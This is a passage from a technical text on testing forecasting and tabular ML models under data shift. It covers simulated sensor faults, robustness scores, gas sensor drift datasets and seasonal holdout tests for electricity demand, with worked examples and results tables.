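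Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each change with an operation suited to it. For a failed join, the pipeline's metadata show which rows had no match. The tester measures the failure rate in the new data, breaks joins in the reference data until they fail at the same rate, and fills the gaps as the live pipeline does, leaving the outcomes unchanged. They define similar operations for five other faults: a missing field, a stale daily snapshot, a delayed stream of events, a changed mapping between categories, and a new version of a calculation.

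The tester then reweights the reference records to match the current users, with weights P_new(A) / P_ref(A). A contains only variables that the fault did not affect or, if the fault affected rows at random, values from the unaffected rows. In the invented example, 10% of users would still be inactive among the rows flagged as successfully joined, so the users have not changed. The weights do not account for any change that A does not capture. If the activity counts are unusable and the tester weights by age and country instead, the tester will miss a drop in listening within each age group.

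The researchers tested this on the twelve public datasets of TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with known differences between populations, and on records of streaming subscribers, taxi trips and loans. They added simulated faults to the evaluation data, so they knew the true performance. The next table gives the average error of the F1 estimates, in hundredths, when the fault was missing data.

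| Estimate | TableShift | Streaming | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 |
| Importance weighting | 3.99 | 9.87 | 3.45 |
| Optimal transport | 12.22 | 15.71 | 4.22 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 3.95 | 10.23 | 3.08 |
| Reproduce the population change only | 3.80 | 9.51 | 3.29 |
| Reproduce both | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 |

Across all datasets, types of fault and performance measures, reproducing both changes gave the lowest error in 27 of 30 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions were for F1 on the loan data. The remaining errors are still too large for some uses. For example, a developer could not use an estimate that is off by 0.07 on average to enforce a rule that tolerates a loss of 0.05.

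A second experiment measured how much performance engineers would regain by repairing a fault, which equals the loss the fault causes. Estimates based on the current population were more accurate than estimates based on the reference population in all 30 comparisons. The same fault can therefore reduce performance by different amounts depending on who the users are or, for the utility, on the season. A drift test that uses only January hours may give a wrong estimate of how much drift will reduce performance in July.

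In a twelve-week simulation with the streaming data, the size of a fault was a poor predictor of how much it harmed performance. In week 6, a join failed for many users, but repairing it would have improved performance only slightly. In week 12, replacing an outdated activity snapshot with a current one would have lowered F1. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The drop was already in the data before the researchers added any faults, and they did not establish its cause.

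The main experiments assume that engineers have identified every fault correctly. When four faults occurred at once, errors grew with the number the tester did not know about, but the researchers did not test the effect of identifying the wrong fault. The method also starts from failure rates and inputs that a live system has already recorded. Before release, a developer has neither and must get both from a shift rule. The results are therefore evidence about how to simulate a known change correctly, not about whether developers foresee the right changes.

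### A comparison on hospital records

With real faults, engineers can sometimes separate the two causes by recording the same events twice. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Mind the Performance Gap* for a model that predicts which hospital patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, an intestinal infection. They had evaluated the model on 2019–20 records from a research database. In 2020–21 they ran it daily on live data, which arrive sooner but with less processing. They later extracted the same 2020–21 hospital stays, 26,864 in total, from the research database.

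| Data | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ in the patients and their care, and the last two only in how the hospital's systems delivered the data. The model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, but its AUC then fell by 0.016 with the live data. Ötles and colleagues conclude that the data infrastructure caused most of the decline, although the 0.016 drop was not statistically significant. By contrast, the Brier score, which measures the error of the predicted probabilities, worsened by 0.023 in the second year and by only another 0.003 with the live data.

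### When both change

Some conditions change both the process and its measurement. Suppose that above 20 °C the town's demand rises by 3 MW per degree from a minimum of 60 MW, and that strong sun heats the thermometer's housing. On a day at 30 °C, demand is 90 MW and the thermometer reads 32 °C. A model that learned the right curve from accurate readings forecasts 96 MW, which is 6 MW too high. A summer test with accurate temperatures would show no error. A drift test that adds two degrees to winter readings would show a forecast 4 MW too low, an error of the wrong size and in the wrong direction. The tester has to start with a summer hour and its actual demand, then alter the reading. If earlier summer records already contain the bias, adding it again would count it twice.

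Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe a model that outlines brain tumours, trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients. A clinic then uses it with weaker scanners and patients of other ages. The scanner changes the image, while the patients' ages change both the brains and how common each type of tumour is, so correcting for the scanner alone would not be enough. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that methods which work against changes in image acquisition fail when the frequency of disease changes.

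In the tumour example, radiologists draw the outlines by looking at the scan, so a blurrier scan can change the outline that is recorded as the correct answer. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion, by contrast, cannot change the biopsy result. Castro and colleagues test whether the image causes the label by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had altered the image beforehand. If it would, as with the tumour outlines, a tester who blurs a scan must decide whether the model should match the outline drawn on the sharp scan or the one a radiologist would draw on the blurred scan.

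A faulty reading can also change the quantity being predicted. If the town's heating controls use the same thermometer as the forecast, three degrees of upward drift will turn the heating down, and actual demand will fall. The old demand would then no longer be the correct answer, and the developers would need records from an earlier fault or a model of the heating controls to work out the new one.

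## Sensor drift and other measurement faults as test rules

Gas sensors drift because they age, collect contamination and respond to changes in their surroundings, according to Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*. Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, add mechanical wear and poisoning. The cause of an error often suggests how to simulate it. For example, an aged sensor may lose sensitivity and give smaller readings under the same conditions, so the tester can multiply its readings by a factor below 1. A thermometer in a housing that traps heat reads too high, so the tester can add a few degrees to its readings. Some faults arise outside the sensor, for instance when a network connection fails or two clocks fall out of sync.

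### Formulas for the common faults

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the usual sensor faults. Its benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, alters the recent readings that a forecasting model receives but not the future values it has to predict. In the table, x(i) is a sensor's reading at time step i, x′(i) is the altered reading, and k is the last step before the fault. One SD is the standard deviation of that sensor's training data.

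| Fault | Formula | Strongest setting in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | x′(i) = x(i) + b | b = 0.75 SD |
| Gain | x′(i) = g · x(i) | g = 0.25 |
| Noise | x′(i) = x(i) + σz(i), with z(i) random from a standard normal distribution | σ = 1 SD |
| Spike | x′(u) = x(u) + h at one random step u | h = 7.5 SD |
| Stuck reading | x′(k + i) = x(k) | Every step after the first |
| Missing data | x′(k + i) = x(k) in all sensors at once | About half of the input |
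| Wrong timing | x′(k + i) = x(k + i/ρ), interpolated between readings | ρ = 5 (too slow) or 0.1 (too fast) |

If the true readings are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, a timing fault with ρ = 2 turns them into 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The missing-data formula looks like the one for a stuck sensor because many live systems fill a gap with the last valid value. A system could flag a gap for the model, but a stuck sensor keeps sending plausible numbers, so the system would have to detect that fault before it could flag it.

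A gain fault affects standardised readings differently from raw ones. Developers usually standardise readings before passing them to a model, by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. SensorFault-Bench applies its faults after this step, so a gain of 0.5 halves the distance from the mean. With a mean of 5 °C, a true temperature of 15 °C becomes 10 °C. A thermometer that showed half the true temperature in degrees Celsius would read 7.5 °C. To simulate that thermometer, a tester has to apply the gain to the raw readings.

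Published fault sizes informed some of the strongest settings. The aerospace literature, for example, reports gain factors of 0.3 to 0.7 and offsets of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value. Other settings are round numbers that make datasets comparable. If a town's winter temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 °C, the strongest offset is 3.75 °C and the strongest spike is 37.5 °C. The utility's technicians expect at most about 3 °C of drift per year, so the utility should use its own range.

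A rule also has to specify how many sensors fail together. Most faults in SensorFault-Bench affect at most half of the eligible sensors, but the researchers cite a buoy whose low battery disturbed every temperature sensor at once.

### Constant offsets and slow ramps

Forecasting benchmarks often call a constant offset "drift", although real drift grows. If a thermometer's error grows by r degrees per hour after a service, the error is rt after t hours and changes by rw over an input window of w hours. At 3 °C per year, the error reaches 1.5 °C six months after the service but changes by only 0.03 °C within a 96-hour window. The error is therefore practically a constant offset within each window, and the tester can cover its growth by repeating the test with several offsets.

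Adding a constant offset to every reading is a poor way to simulate drift when a single forecast combines readings from different stages of the drift. Suppose the model uses the difference between today's temperature and the temperature on the same date last year. In the test, both readings shift by the same amount, so the error cancels out and the model appears unaffected. In deployment, last year's reading was accurate and today's is 3 °C too high, so the difference is wrong by 3 °C.

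Fast drift causes a similar problem. If a damaged thermometer gains 1 °C in four days, a model that extrapolates recent trends will continue the false warming into its forecast. To test for this, the rule should use a ramp, x′(i) = x(i) + ri. SensorFault-Bench includes a ramp among its training faults but scores models only on the constant offset.

### How a two-degree error affects the score

Take a larger town, for which a model forecasts winter demand as 1000 − 20T megawatts, where T is the thermometer reading in °C. On accurate readings the mean squared error is 900, which corresponds to a typical error of 30 MW. A thermometer that reads δ degrees too high lowers every forecast by 20δ MW. If the model's original errors average zero, the new mean squared error is

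MSE(δ) = 900 + (20δ)².

At 2 °C the added bias is 40 MW, so the mean squared error rises to 900 + 1600 = 2500. The *degradation ratio*, a model's error under the fault divided by its error without it, is 2500 / 900, or about 2.8.

Many benchmarks average over a range of severities instead. If δ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2 °C, the average of δ² is 4/3, and the average degradation ratio is 1 + 400 × (4/3) / 900, or about 1.6. A rule that allows an average ratio of up to 2 would pass this model, even though the model's ratio exceeds 2 at every offset above 1.5 °C.

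If the thermometer drifts steadily from 0 to 2 °C between services, the ratio averages 1.6 over the whole interval and is about 2.8 in the last days. Developers can also weight the offsets by how likely they expect each one to be. The technicians estimated that a thermometer's offset after one year would be 1.8 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, which makes the average of δ² equal to 3.6 and the expected ratio 2.6.

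How much the error grows also depends on the measure used. For the same forecasts, the root mean squared error rises from 30 to 50 MW at 2 °C, a ratio of only 1.7.

A ratio also penalises more accurate models. Suppose a second model responds to temperature in the same way but has a mean squared error of only 400 on accurate readings. At 2 °C its error is 2000 and its degradation ratio is 5. The second model looks much less robust than the first, even though its forecasts are better with both the accurate and the faulty thermometer.

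### A robustness score for forecasting models

Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, combine many such tests into one score. They represent each fault by a *disturbance function*

d(s, X, Y) = (Xₛ, Yₛ),

where X contains the recent readings, Y contains the future readings that the model should forecast, and s is the severity. At s = 0 the data stay as they are, and at s = 1 the fault has its greatest realistic strength. For noise, the function is d(s, X, Y) = (X + sZ, Y), with Z random from a standard normal distribution.

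Most of the disturbances do not change the target Y, since a forecast of a sensor's faulty readings would be useless. Missing data is the exception, because the model has to forecast from the last available readings, which changes the period it must predict.

For a model f and an error measure μ, the *relative performance* at severity s is

μ_rel = (μ(f(X), Y) + ε) / (μ(f(Xₛ), Yₛ) + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the degradation ratio turned upside down, so 1 means no loss and values near 0 mean a severe loss. The score for one fault averages relative performance over all severities and test cases, and the overall score multiplies the results for all faults:

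R_d = E[∫₀¹ μ_rel ds],  R = ∏ R_d.

The researchers multiplied the scores instead of averaging them because an average could hide a complete failure on one fault. Multiplying also compounds moderate losses, so ten scores of 0.9 give a product of about 0.35.

For the thermometer, s = δ/2 and relative performance is a ratio of mean squared errors, so the score is ∫₀¹ 900 / (900 + 1600s²) ds, or about 0.70. At the full 2 °C of drift, relative performance is only 900 / 2500 = 0.36.

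However, the published definition computes the ratio for each test case before averaging, which can change the result considerably. Suppose the model's forecast is 30 MW too high in one hour and 30 MW too low in another. With the thermometer reading 2 °C too high, both forecasts fall by 40 MW, and the errors become −10 and −70 MW. The squared errors are 100 and 4900, so relative performance is 9 in the first hour and 0.18 in the second. The average is 4.6, which looks like a large improvement even though the mean squared error has almost tripled. The effect is weaker in the study because each test case covers 30 time steps, over which many errors average out. SensorFault-Bench avoids the problem by averaging the errors before dividing.

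### Results for nine kinds of model

The researchers applied the framework to nine model architectures and six datasets. The data came from household and commercial electricity customers, an electricity transformer (recorded hourly and every 15 minutes), a laboratory water circuit, a scaled-down water treatment plant and a German water supply. Each model received 90 time steps and forecast the next 30. The first 70% of each dataset was used for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. The researchers trained over 10,000 models, including the variants they tried while tuning.

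They then simulated ten disturbances on 10% of the sensors. Six were a constant offset, a fading signal, noise, an outlier, a flat sensor and missing data. Two changed the sampling rate, and two affected sensors with discrete states, such as a valve that is open or closed.

| Model | How it forecasts | Test error (MSE) | Robustness score, mean ± SD across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Linear functions of trend and seasonal parts | 0.2587 | 0.2754 ± 0.2455 |
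| Informer | Attention, in a version for long forecasts | 0.3552 | 0.4748 ± 0.2670 |
| Transformer | Attention, which weighs all time steps against each other | 0.3576 | 0.4745 ± 0.2577 |
| RIMs | Recurrent network of separate modules | 0.3868 | 0.5886 ± 0.2856 |
| MLP | Plain neural network | 0.3916 | 0.4577 ± 0.2494 |
| TCN | Convolutions over time | 0.4362 | 0.4498 ± 0.2814 |
| GRU | Recurrent network, which reads steps in order and keeps a memory | 0.4620 | 0.5948 ± 0.3543 |
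| LSTM | Recurrent network with a more elaborate memory | 0.5016 | 0.6411 ± 0.3412 |
| Mamba | State-space model, which updates a compact summary of the past | 0.7177 | 0.5186 ± 0.3804 |

DLinear had the lowest test error but also the lowest robustness score, so a developer who picked a model by test error alone would have chosen the one that lost the most accuracy, relative to its own baseline, when sensors failed. LSTM had the highest robustness score and the second-highest test error.

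The score compares each model only with itself, so it does not show that LSTM forecasts better than DLinear with faulty sensors. DLinear's average error could almost double before it reached the error LSTM makes without any fault. DLinear is like the more accurate model in the thermometer example.

The results also vary widely between datasets. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is 0.30 to 0.98 for LSTM and 0.03 to 0.52 for DLinear, so the two ranges overlap. The averages don't show whether LSTM was more robust on every dataset or only on some. Mamba has the largest spread. The paper describes Mamba's robustness as poor and that of the two attention-based models as moderate, but Mamba's average of 0.5186 is higher than either of theirs.

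Missing data worsened forecasts the most overall, though the recurrent networks and Mamba withstood it better than the other models. The researchers suggest that recurrent networks rely more on recent readings, so a fault earlier in the window affects them less. On the water treatment data, outliers and oscillating discrete sensors worsened DLinear's forecasts, but changes in the sampling rate did not. Longer gaps sometimes improved forecasts, which the researchers attribute to such data being periodic.

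The ordinary test data come from a later period than the validation data, so they include any real changes in between. From validation to test, DLinear's error rose by 19%, from 0.2174 to 0.2587, while LSTM's almost doubled, from 0.2575 to 0.5016. Robustness to the simulated faults therefore did not correspond to stability over time. The comparison is rough because the researchers also used the validation data to select the models.

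### Recorded drift in gas sensors

Tests with simulated offsets are useful only to the extent that the offsets resemble real sensor faults. Windmann and colleagues (2026) caution that developers must validate results on simulated faults against recorded faults from the intended system. Recorded drift with reliable correct answers is rare, because someone has to know the true value while the sensor's readings are wrong.

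A widely used sensor drift dataset comes from *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (Vergara et al., 2012). It contains 13,910 measurements of six gases, taken over 36 months at the University of California San Diego (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset*, 2012). A classifier has to identify the gas from the responses of 16 metal-oxide sensors, whose electrical resistance changes when a gas reaches them.

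Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta (2015) describe the procedure in *Chemical gas sensor array dataset*. For each measurement, the researchers passed dry air over the sensors for 50 seconds, added one gas at a known concentration for 100 seconds, then returned to clean air for 200 seconds. They kept the gas flow and heater voltage constant and presented the gases in random order. Because they chose the gas themselves, the correct answer is known for certain however much the sensors have drifted. They summarised each response in eight numbers per sensor, or 128 in total, and grouped the measurements into ten batches by date. According to Schaller and colleagues, they deliberately waited five months before the last batch so that the sensors would become contaminated.

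The dataset's documentation reports cross-validation accuracies of 98.9% to 100% within each of the first nine batches. So the sensors still distinguish the gases as they age, but the pattern that identifies each gas changes.

Schaller and colleagues measured how well a classifier performs when it does not see later patterns during training. They first ran ten-fold cross-validation on the whole dataset, splitting it at random into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. They then trained on batches 1 to 5, which cover the first 16 months, and tested on batches 6 to 10. The table shows F1-scores.

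| Classifier | Random split | Early batches to later batches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble from the 2012 paper | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| AutoML-DC, the researchers' own method | 0.99 | 0.76 |

A random split puts measurements from every stage of the drift into the training data, which explains the high scores. AutoML-DC, which automatically selects and combines several models, performed best on the later batches, but its score still fell by 0.23.

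Some of the loss is due to a change in the mix of gases rather than to drift. Fonollosa and colleagues report 79 toluene measurements among the 3,633 in batches 1 to 5 (2%), with none in batches 3 to 5, and 1,754 among the 10,277 in the later batches (17%). A classifier that never recognised toluene would lose 17 percentage points of accuracy on the later batches even if the sensors had not drifted. That is too little to explain most of the declines in the table, but a tester who wants to isolate drift should keep each gas's share the same in every batch.

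### Whether early drift predicts later drift

A developer can write a drift rule before release only if the sensors' early behaviour gives some indication of what comes next. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, tested this on the gas data as part of a study of models that nobody updates after release. The study starts from a bound on how much a model's expected loss r can vary over a period of length T:

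Var(r) ≤ (β²T / π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(Xₜ)Ẋₜ‖² dt.

Here Ẋₜ is the speed and direction in which the inputs move, J is the model's sensitivity to each input, and β limits how strongly the loss responds to a change in the model's output. For the town's thermometer, J is −20 MW per °C, so if the thermometer drifts by 2 °C a year, the product JẊₜ is −40 MW per year. Drift in an input that the model ignores adds nothing to this product, however large the drift.

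For the gas data, Landers estimated the four main directions of drift among the 128 features, using only data from before deployment. He trained classifiers to be less sensitive along those directions. They did better in the later batches than classifiers trained the same way using ten random sets of four directions, which suggests that early drift contains information about later drift. Adding a weaker penalty on sensitivity along all other directions reduced the loss further in all ten paired runs, so the early estimate was probably incomplete.

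The bound does not strictly apply to these data because it assumes pure covariate shift, and sensor drift also changes what a given reading means.

### What simulations leave out

The gas sensors' drift is more complicated than a constant offset. All 16 sensors aged together, whereas the 2025 framework disturbs only a tenth of the sensors in each test. Schaller and colleagues also describe a mix of short-term and long-term effects that grows irregularly.

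They conclude that much of the drift is linear, because a support vector machine reached a cross-validation accuracy of 0.97 with linear boundaries and 0.98 with curved ones. But this test pooled all batches, so it shows that nearly straight boundaries can separate the gases once the classifier has seen every stage of the drift. It doesn't show that the readings move along a straight line or at a steady rate.

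*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) examines a different collection, which Vergara and colleagues published in 2013 and which contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases by 72 sensors in a wind tunnel over 16 months. The paper reports that the sensors' readings before any gas arrived were largely sufficient to identify the gas that followed, because the researchers had recorded the gases in separate blocks of time and the sensors drifted between blocks. Subtracting each sensor's starting value did not remove the problem. A classifier can therefore score well on this collection by recognising when a measurement took place. The random order of gases in the 2012 dataset reduces this risk.

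Both collections come from laboratories, where temperature, humidity and background pollution vary less than outdoors. *Variational Autoencoder for Calibration* (2025) uses a roadside dataset from a polluted Italian city, with 9,358 hourly averages from five metal-oxide sensors and readings from a certified analyser next to them. The analyser provides the true concentrations, so a developer can see how the sensors' errors change over time. But the pollution also changed during the recording, and the sensors react to more than one gas, so a drop in a model's accuracy on these data can have several causes.

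Windmann and colleagues suggest field studies that compare how models rank under simulated and recorded faults. The 2012 gas data would allow a small version of this. An extended release, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013), adds the concentration of each measurement. A developer could match early and late measurements of the same gas at the same concentration and fit

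late response = b + g × early response

for each sensor. This gives an offset b and a gain g from real ageing. The developer could then apply them to other early measurements and compare the classifiers' losses on the simulated data with their losses on the late batches. If the simulated losses were much smaller, offset and gain alone would not be an adequate rule for these sensors.

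## Seasonality as a test rule

In the larger town, a model forecasts demand as 1000 − 20T megawatts at an outdoor temperature of T °C. Its developers trained it on records from October to March, and the formula fits those months well. Suppose that above 20 °C residents switch on air conditioners, and demand rises by 15 MW per degree from a minimum of 600 MW. On a July afternoon at 30 °C, the model predicts 400 MW while the town uses 750 MW. The gap grows by 35 MW with each additional degree.

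The method for a drifting thermometer would measure this error incorrectly. If a tester adds 25 degrees to a January reading of 5 °C and keeps the metered demand of 900 MW, the model again predicts 400 MW, and the test shows an error of 500 MW instead of 350. A change of season is a process change, so the tester has to find the new correct demand. Other inputs change too, as days get longer, schools close and the air becomes drier or more humid. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, reports a correlation of about −0.8 between temperature and humidity in Erbil, Iraq. Raising only the temperature there would create hot days with January's humidity, which rarely occur.

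General knowledge about seasons doesn't always give the correct answer either. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) shows the V-shaped curve that the example assumes, with demand lowest at 57 °F (about 14 °C). In Erbil, summer days regularly pass 45 °C, but average metered use in 38 homes fell steadily from about 29 kWh per day at 5 °C to 17 kWh at 40 °C. Neupane suggests that residents may run their cooling on private generators, which the meters don't record, or use evaporative coolers, which need little power. A tester who applied the V-shaped curve to these homes would mark correct summer forecasts as errors.

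The Erbil weather data are doubtful. On 68% of the days, the temperature is identical to that of at least two other days, and Neupane suspects that the record repeats one annual sequence three times. But the seasonal pattern is visible from the calendar alone, since homes used 27% more than their average in January and 22% less in July.

### Holding out a season

The most direct source of correct answers is a past summer. Developers with several years of records can train on the colder months and test on the warmer ones, using the demand that the meters recorded. With illustrative numbers, the rule could look like this:

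| Part | Summer rule |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Train on October to March of every year on record. Test on April to September of the same years. |
| Operation | None. The tester uses the recorded inputs as they are. |
| Severity range | Four temperature bands: below 20 °C, 20 to 25 °C, 25 to 30 °C, and above 30 °C. |
| Required behaviour | The forecasts should match the metered demand in the same hours. |
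| Tolerated loss | In each band, the mean absolute error may be at most 25% higher than that of a model trained on the warmer months. |

All the variables move together in such a test because the data come from a real season. But the tester can't make that season more severe. If no summer on record passed 35 °C, for example, the rule can't test a model at 38 °C. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) point out in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that tests on recorded shifts don't show how the same shift would behave if it were more severe.

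The utility may also never release the model it tested. If the developers train the final version on all twelve months, the held-out result measures how well their training method handles an unseen season, and they still need to test the final version on a later summer. A utility with only one winter of records can't run the test with its own data, but it could use summer records from a neighbouring town if residents there respond to heat in the same way.

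The tolerated loss compares two models on the same season because some seasons are harder to forecast than others. *SwAIther-Precip* (2026) evaluates a model for Swiss precipitation whose mean squared error in wet conditions was 2.4 in winter and 31.5 in summer. The paper attributes this thirteenfold difference mainly to summer storms, which are hard to predict whatever data the developers use for training. A tester can separate difficulty from shift with the ratio

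e = L(f_winter, summer) / L(f_summer, summer),

where L is the error on summer test data, f_winter is a model trained on winter and f_summer is one trained on other summer data. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, use such a ratio for climate models, in a study where losses between seasons also predicted losses under a later shift. Suppose f_winter has an average error of 24 MW in winter and 120 MW in summer, and f_summer has 40 MW in summer. The error of f_winter is five times higher in summer than in winter, but only three times higher than that of a model that knows summers.

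Both models need the same amount of training data, or the ratio will also reflect the difference in quantity. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares random splits with splits by date and handles a similar problem by adding a random split with training sets as small as those in the date splits.

### Why a random split hides the problem

If developers have full years of data and split the hours at random, July appears in both the training set and the test set. The score then measures how well the model fills gaps in a summer it has already seen. A random split can also leak the weather of a particular day. In *RainCheck* (2026), which covers rainfall at a network of stations in Bangladesh, a model given only calendar information predicted next-day rain with an AUC of 0.889 when the rows were split at random. When the training data ended in 1999 and the test data began in 2005, no model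 did better than 0.879, even with the previous week's rainfall.

The calendar model had an advantage because it rains at many stations on the same day. If the training set contains a wet 12 June at one station, the model can predict rain at another station on the same day of that year. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in forecasts of storm damage, where a random split puts nearly identical weather in the training and test sets.

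Splitting by date avoids this, but the test period must still cover the whole year. *Marginal Calibration Masks Generator Differences in Held-Out Evaluation of Multivariate Time Series* (2026) reserves the last two full calendar years of each weather record for testing. It also leaves a 168-hour gap after the training data, because its models use 168-hour sequences and one that crossed the boundary would contain hours from both sets. This design estimates performance in each season for a model trained on all of them, so the summer rule, which deliberately withholds a season, is still needed.

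### Season and trend in a single year

Suppose the town's demand averages 900 MW from October to March and 690 MW from April to September. The season seems to lower demand by 210 MW. But every summer hour in these records is also later than every winter hour, so the difference includes any growth in between. If S is the effect of the season and g is the growth per half-year, then

690 − 900 = S + g,

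which is one equation with two unknowns. A second winter supplies another. If demand then averages 940 MW, it has grown by 40 MW in a year, so g is 20 MW and S is −230 MW.

This calculation assumes steady growth that affects all seasons equally. If residents buy more air conditioners every year, summer demand grows faster than winter demand, and the developers need data from several summers to detect this. Changes in demand between years can be large. In Erbil, the median home used about 24 kWh a day in both 2021 and 2022 but about 21 kWh in 2024, so developers who compared winter 2021 with summer 2024 would attribute part of the decline to the season. The summer rule reduces this problem by using the same years for training and testing.

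### Reweighting and altering the data

Developers who lack a recorded summer can give more weight to the warmest hours they have, or let a parameter set the share of warm hours in the test. Suppose that half of all summer hours are above 20 °C, but only 40 of the 4,368 hours from October to March are. The tester gives those 40 hours half of the total weight. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

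which is the number of equally weighted hours that would give about the same precision. Here it is about 159. Even that is too optimistic because the 40 hours may come from a few October afternoons, when days are shorter than in July and many residents are not yet using air conditioners, or no longer are. And no weight can produce an hour at 30 °C if the records stop at 22 °C.

A tester can avoid that limit by altering the inputs, for example by adding snow to a summer photograph from a vehicle's camera. The snow doesn't change which objects are in the picture, so the old label remains correct for a model that recognises objects. For a model that sets the vehicle's speed, the correct answer may change, and the AutoMT study found that people disagree about how much. The edited picture also leaves out much of winter, such as the low sun, bare trees and early darkness, so a model that tolerates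 the added snow may still fail in a real winter.

Zhao and colleagues argue that robustness tests for forecasting models have a similar gap, because independent noise can't reproduce events in which several variables change together. Their main example is the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor outages occurred together. They propose that every constructed test include the altered input, the altered target where necessary, the operation used, its parameters and a difficulty level. They also propose separate parameters for changes in the process and faults in the measurement, so testers can study each alone and then combine them.

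For the utility, altering the target means calculating summer demand from an assumed response to heat. If the developers assume that demand rises by 15 MW per degree and it really rises by 25, a model could pass the test and still fail in July. Zhao and colleagues reply to critics of synthetic tests that a scenario is valid if it preserves the structure of the real event. But their position paper has no experiments, and the developers in this example don't know the relevant structure, which is how demand responds to heat.

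### Large shifts that did no harm

All of these tests need a measure of severity. An obvious choice is the statistical distance between the usual data and the shifted data, on the assumption that larger shifts do more damage. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested this assumption on road traffic, using cycles shorter than the seasons. They studied Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two pretrained models that forecast a new series from its recent history without training on it. The data came from 1,248 sensors in three datasets: METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, which record vehicle speeds, and LargeST-SD, which counts vehicles.

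The researchers compared weekends with weekdays, off-peak with peak hours, and one geographical cluster of sensors with the rest. They measured the size of each shift with the Wasserstein-1 distance. For single readings, this is the average gap between the two sets after each is sorted from lowest to highest. The table shows this distance and the change in each model's mean absolute error. The distances are comparable only within a dataset because the units differ between datasets.

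| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
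| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Errors fell in seven of the nine settings. With a different grouping of the sensors, the error in the last row rises instead, leaving six. The largest shift in each dataset was the off-peak one, where both models improved. The worst loss for Chronos-2 came from the smallest shift in its dataset.

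Across all 18 results, the rank correlation between distance and loss was −0.51, but this doesn't establish that larger shifts do less harm. The two models faced the same nine shifts, so their results are not independent. Averaging the two results for each shift gave a correlation of −0.47, with a p-value of 0.20. The negative correlation also partly reflects that quiet roads are easier to forecast. When the researchers measured loss relative to a simple historical average, which also benefits from easy periods, the correlation was +0.02. Distance therefore had no detectable relationship with loss in either direction.

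The models' design explains much of this. Chronos-2 takes a window of recent readings x, subtracts its mean m, divides by its standard deviation s, makes a forecast g on that scale and converts the result back:

f(x) = s · g((x − m)/s) + m.

If every reading changes to ax + b, with a > 0, the new mean is am + b and the new standard deviation is as. The standardised window stays the same, so

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b.

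If traffic falls by 100 vehicles at every time step, in both the recent history and the forecast period, the distance is 100. But the forecast also falls by 100, so the error doesn't change. If traffic halves instead, the absolute error also halves and the model appears to improve, although its error as a share of traffic is the same. The choice of error measure can reverse a result. In LargeST-SD's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third while its percentage error rose by 63%.

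Standardisation doesn't remove a change in the shape of the day, such as a missing morning rush. The weekend loss in LargeST-SD occurred mainly on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. Each forecast used the previous 128 hours, so at noon on a Saturday the history went back only to early Monday and included no weekend before that Saturday, whereas by Sunday it included a Saturday. This may explain the difference, though the researchers tried only shorter histories, which did not fix the failure.

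They also trained Graph WaveNet, a neural network for road networks, on different parts of the same data. Its weekend error was 29.3 vehicles per 15 minutes when it was trained on a small sample of weekdays, and 15.4 when it was trained on a sample of the same size that included weekends. The network had therefore lacked weekend examples rather than data in general. The best remedy in the study for the pretrained models was to use Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends, which reduced the weekend error from 26.1 to 21.6.

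### Choosing severity for a seasonal rule

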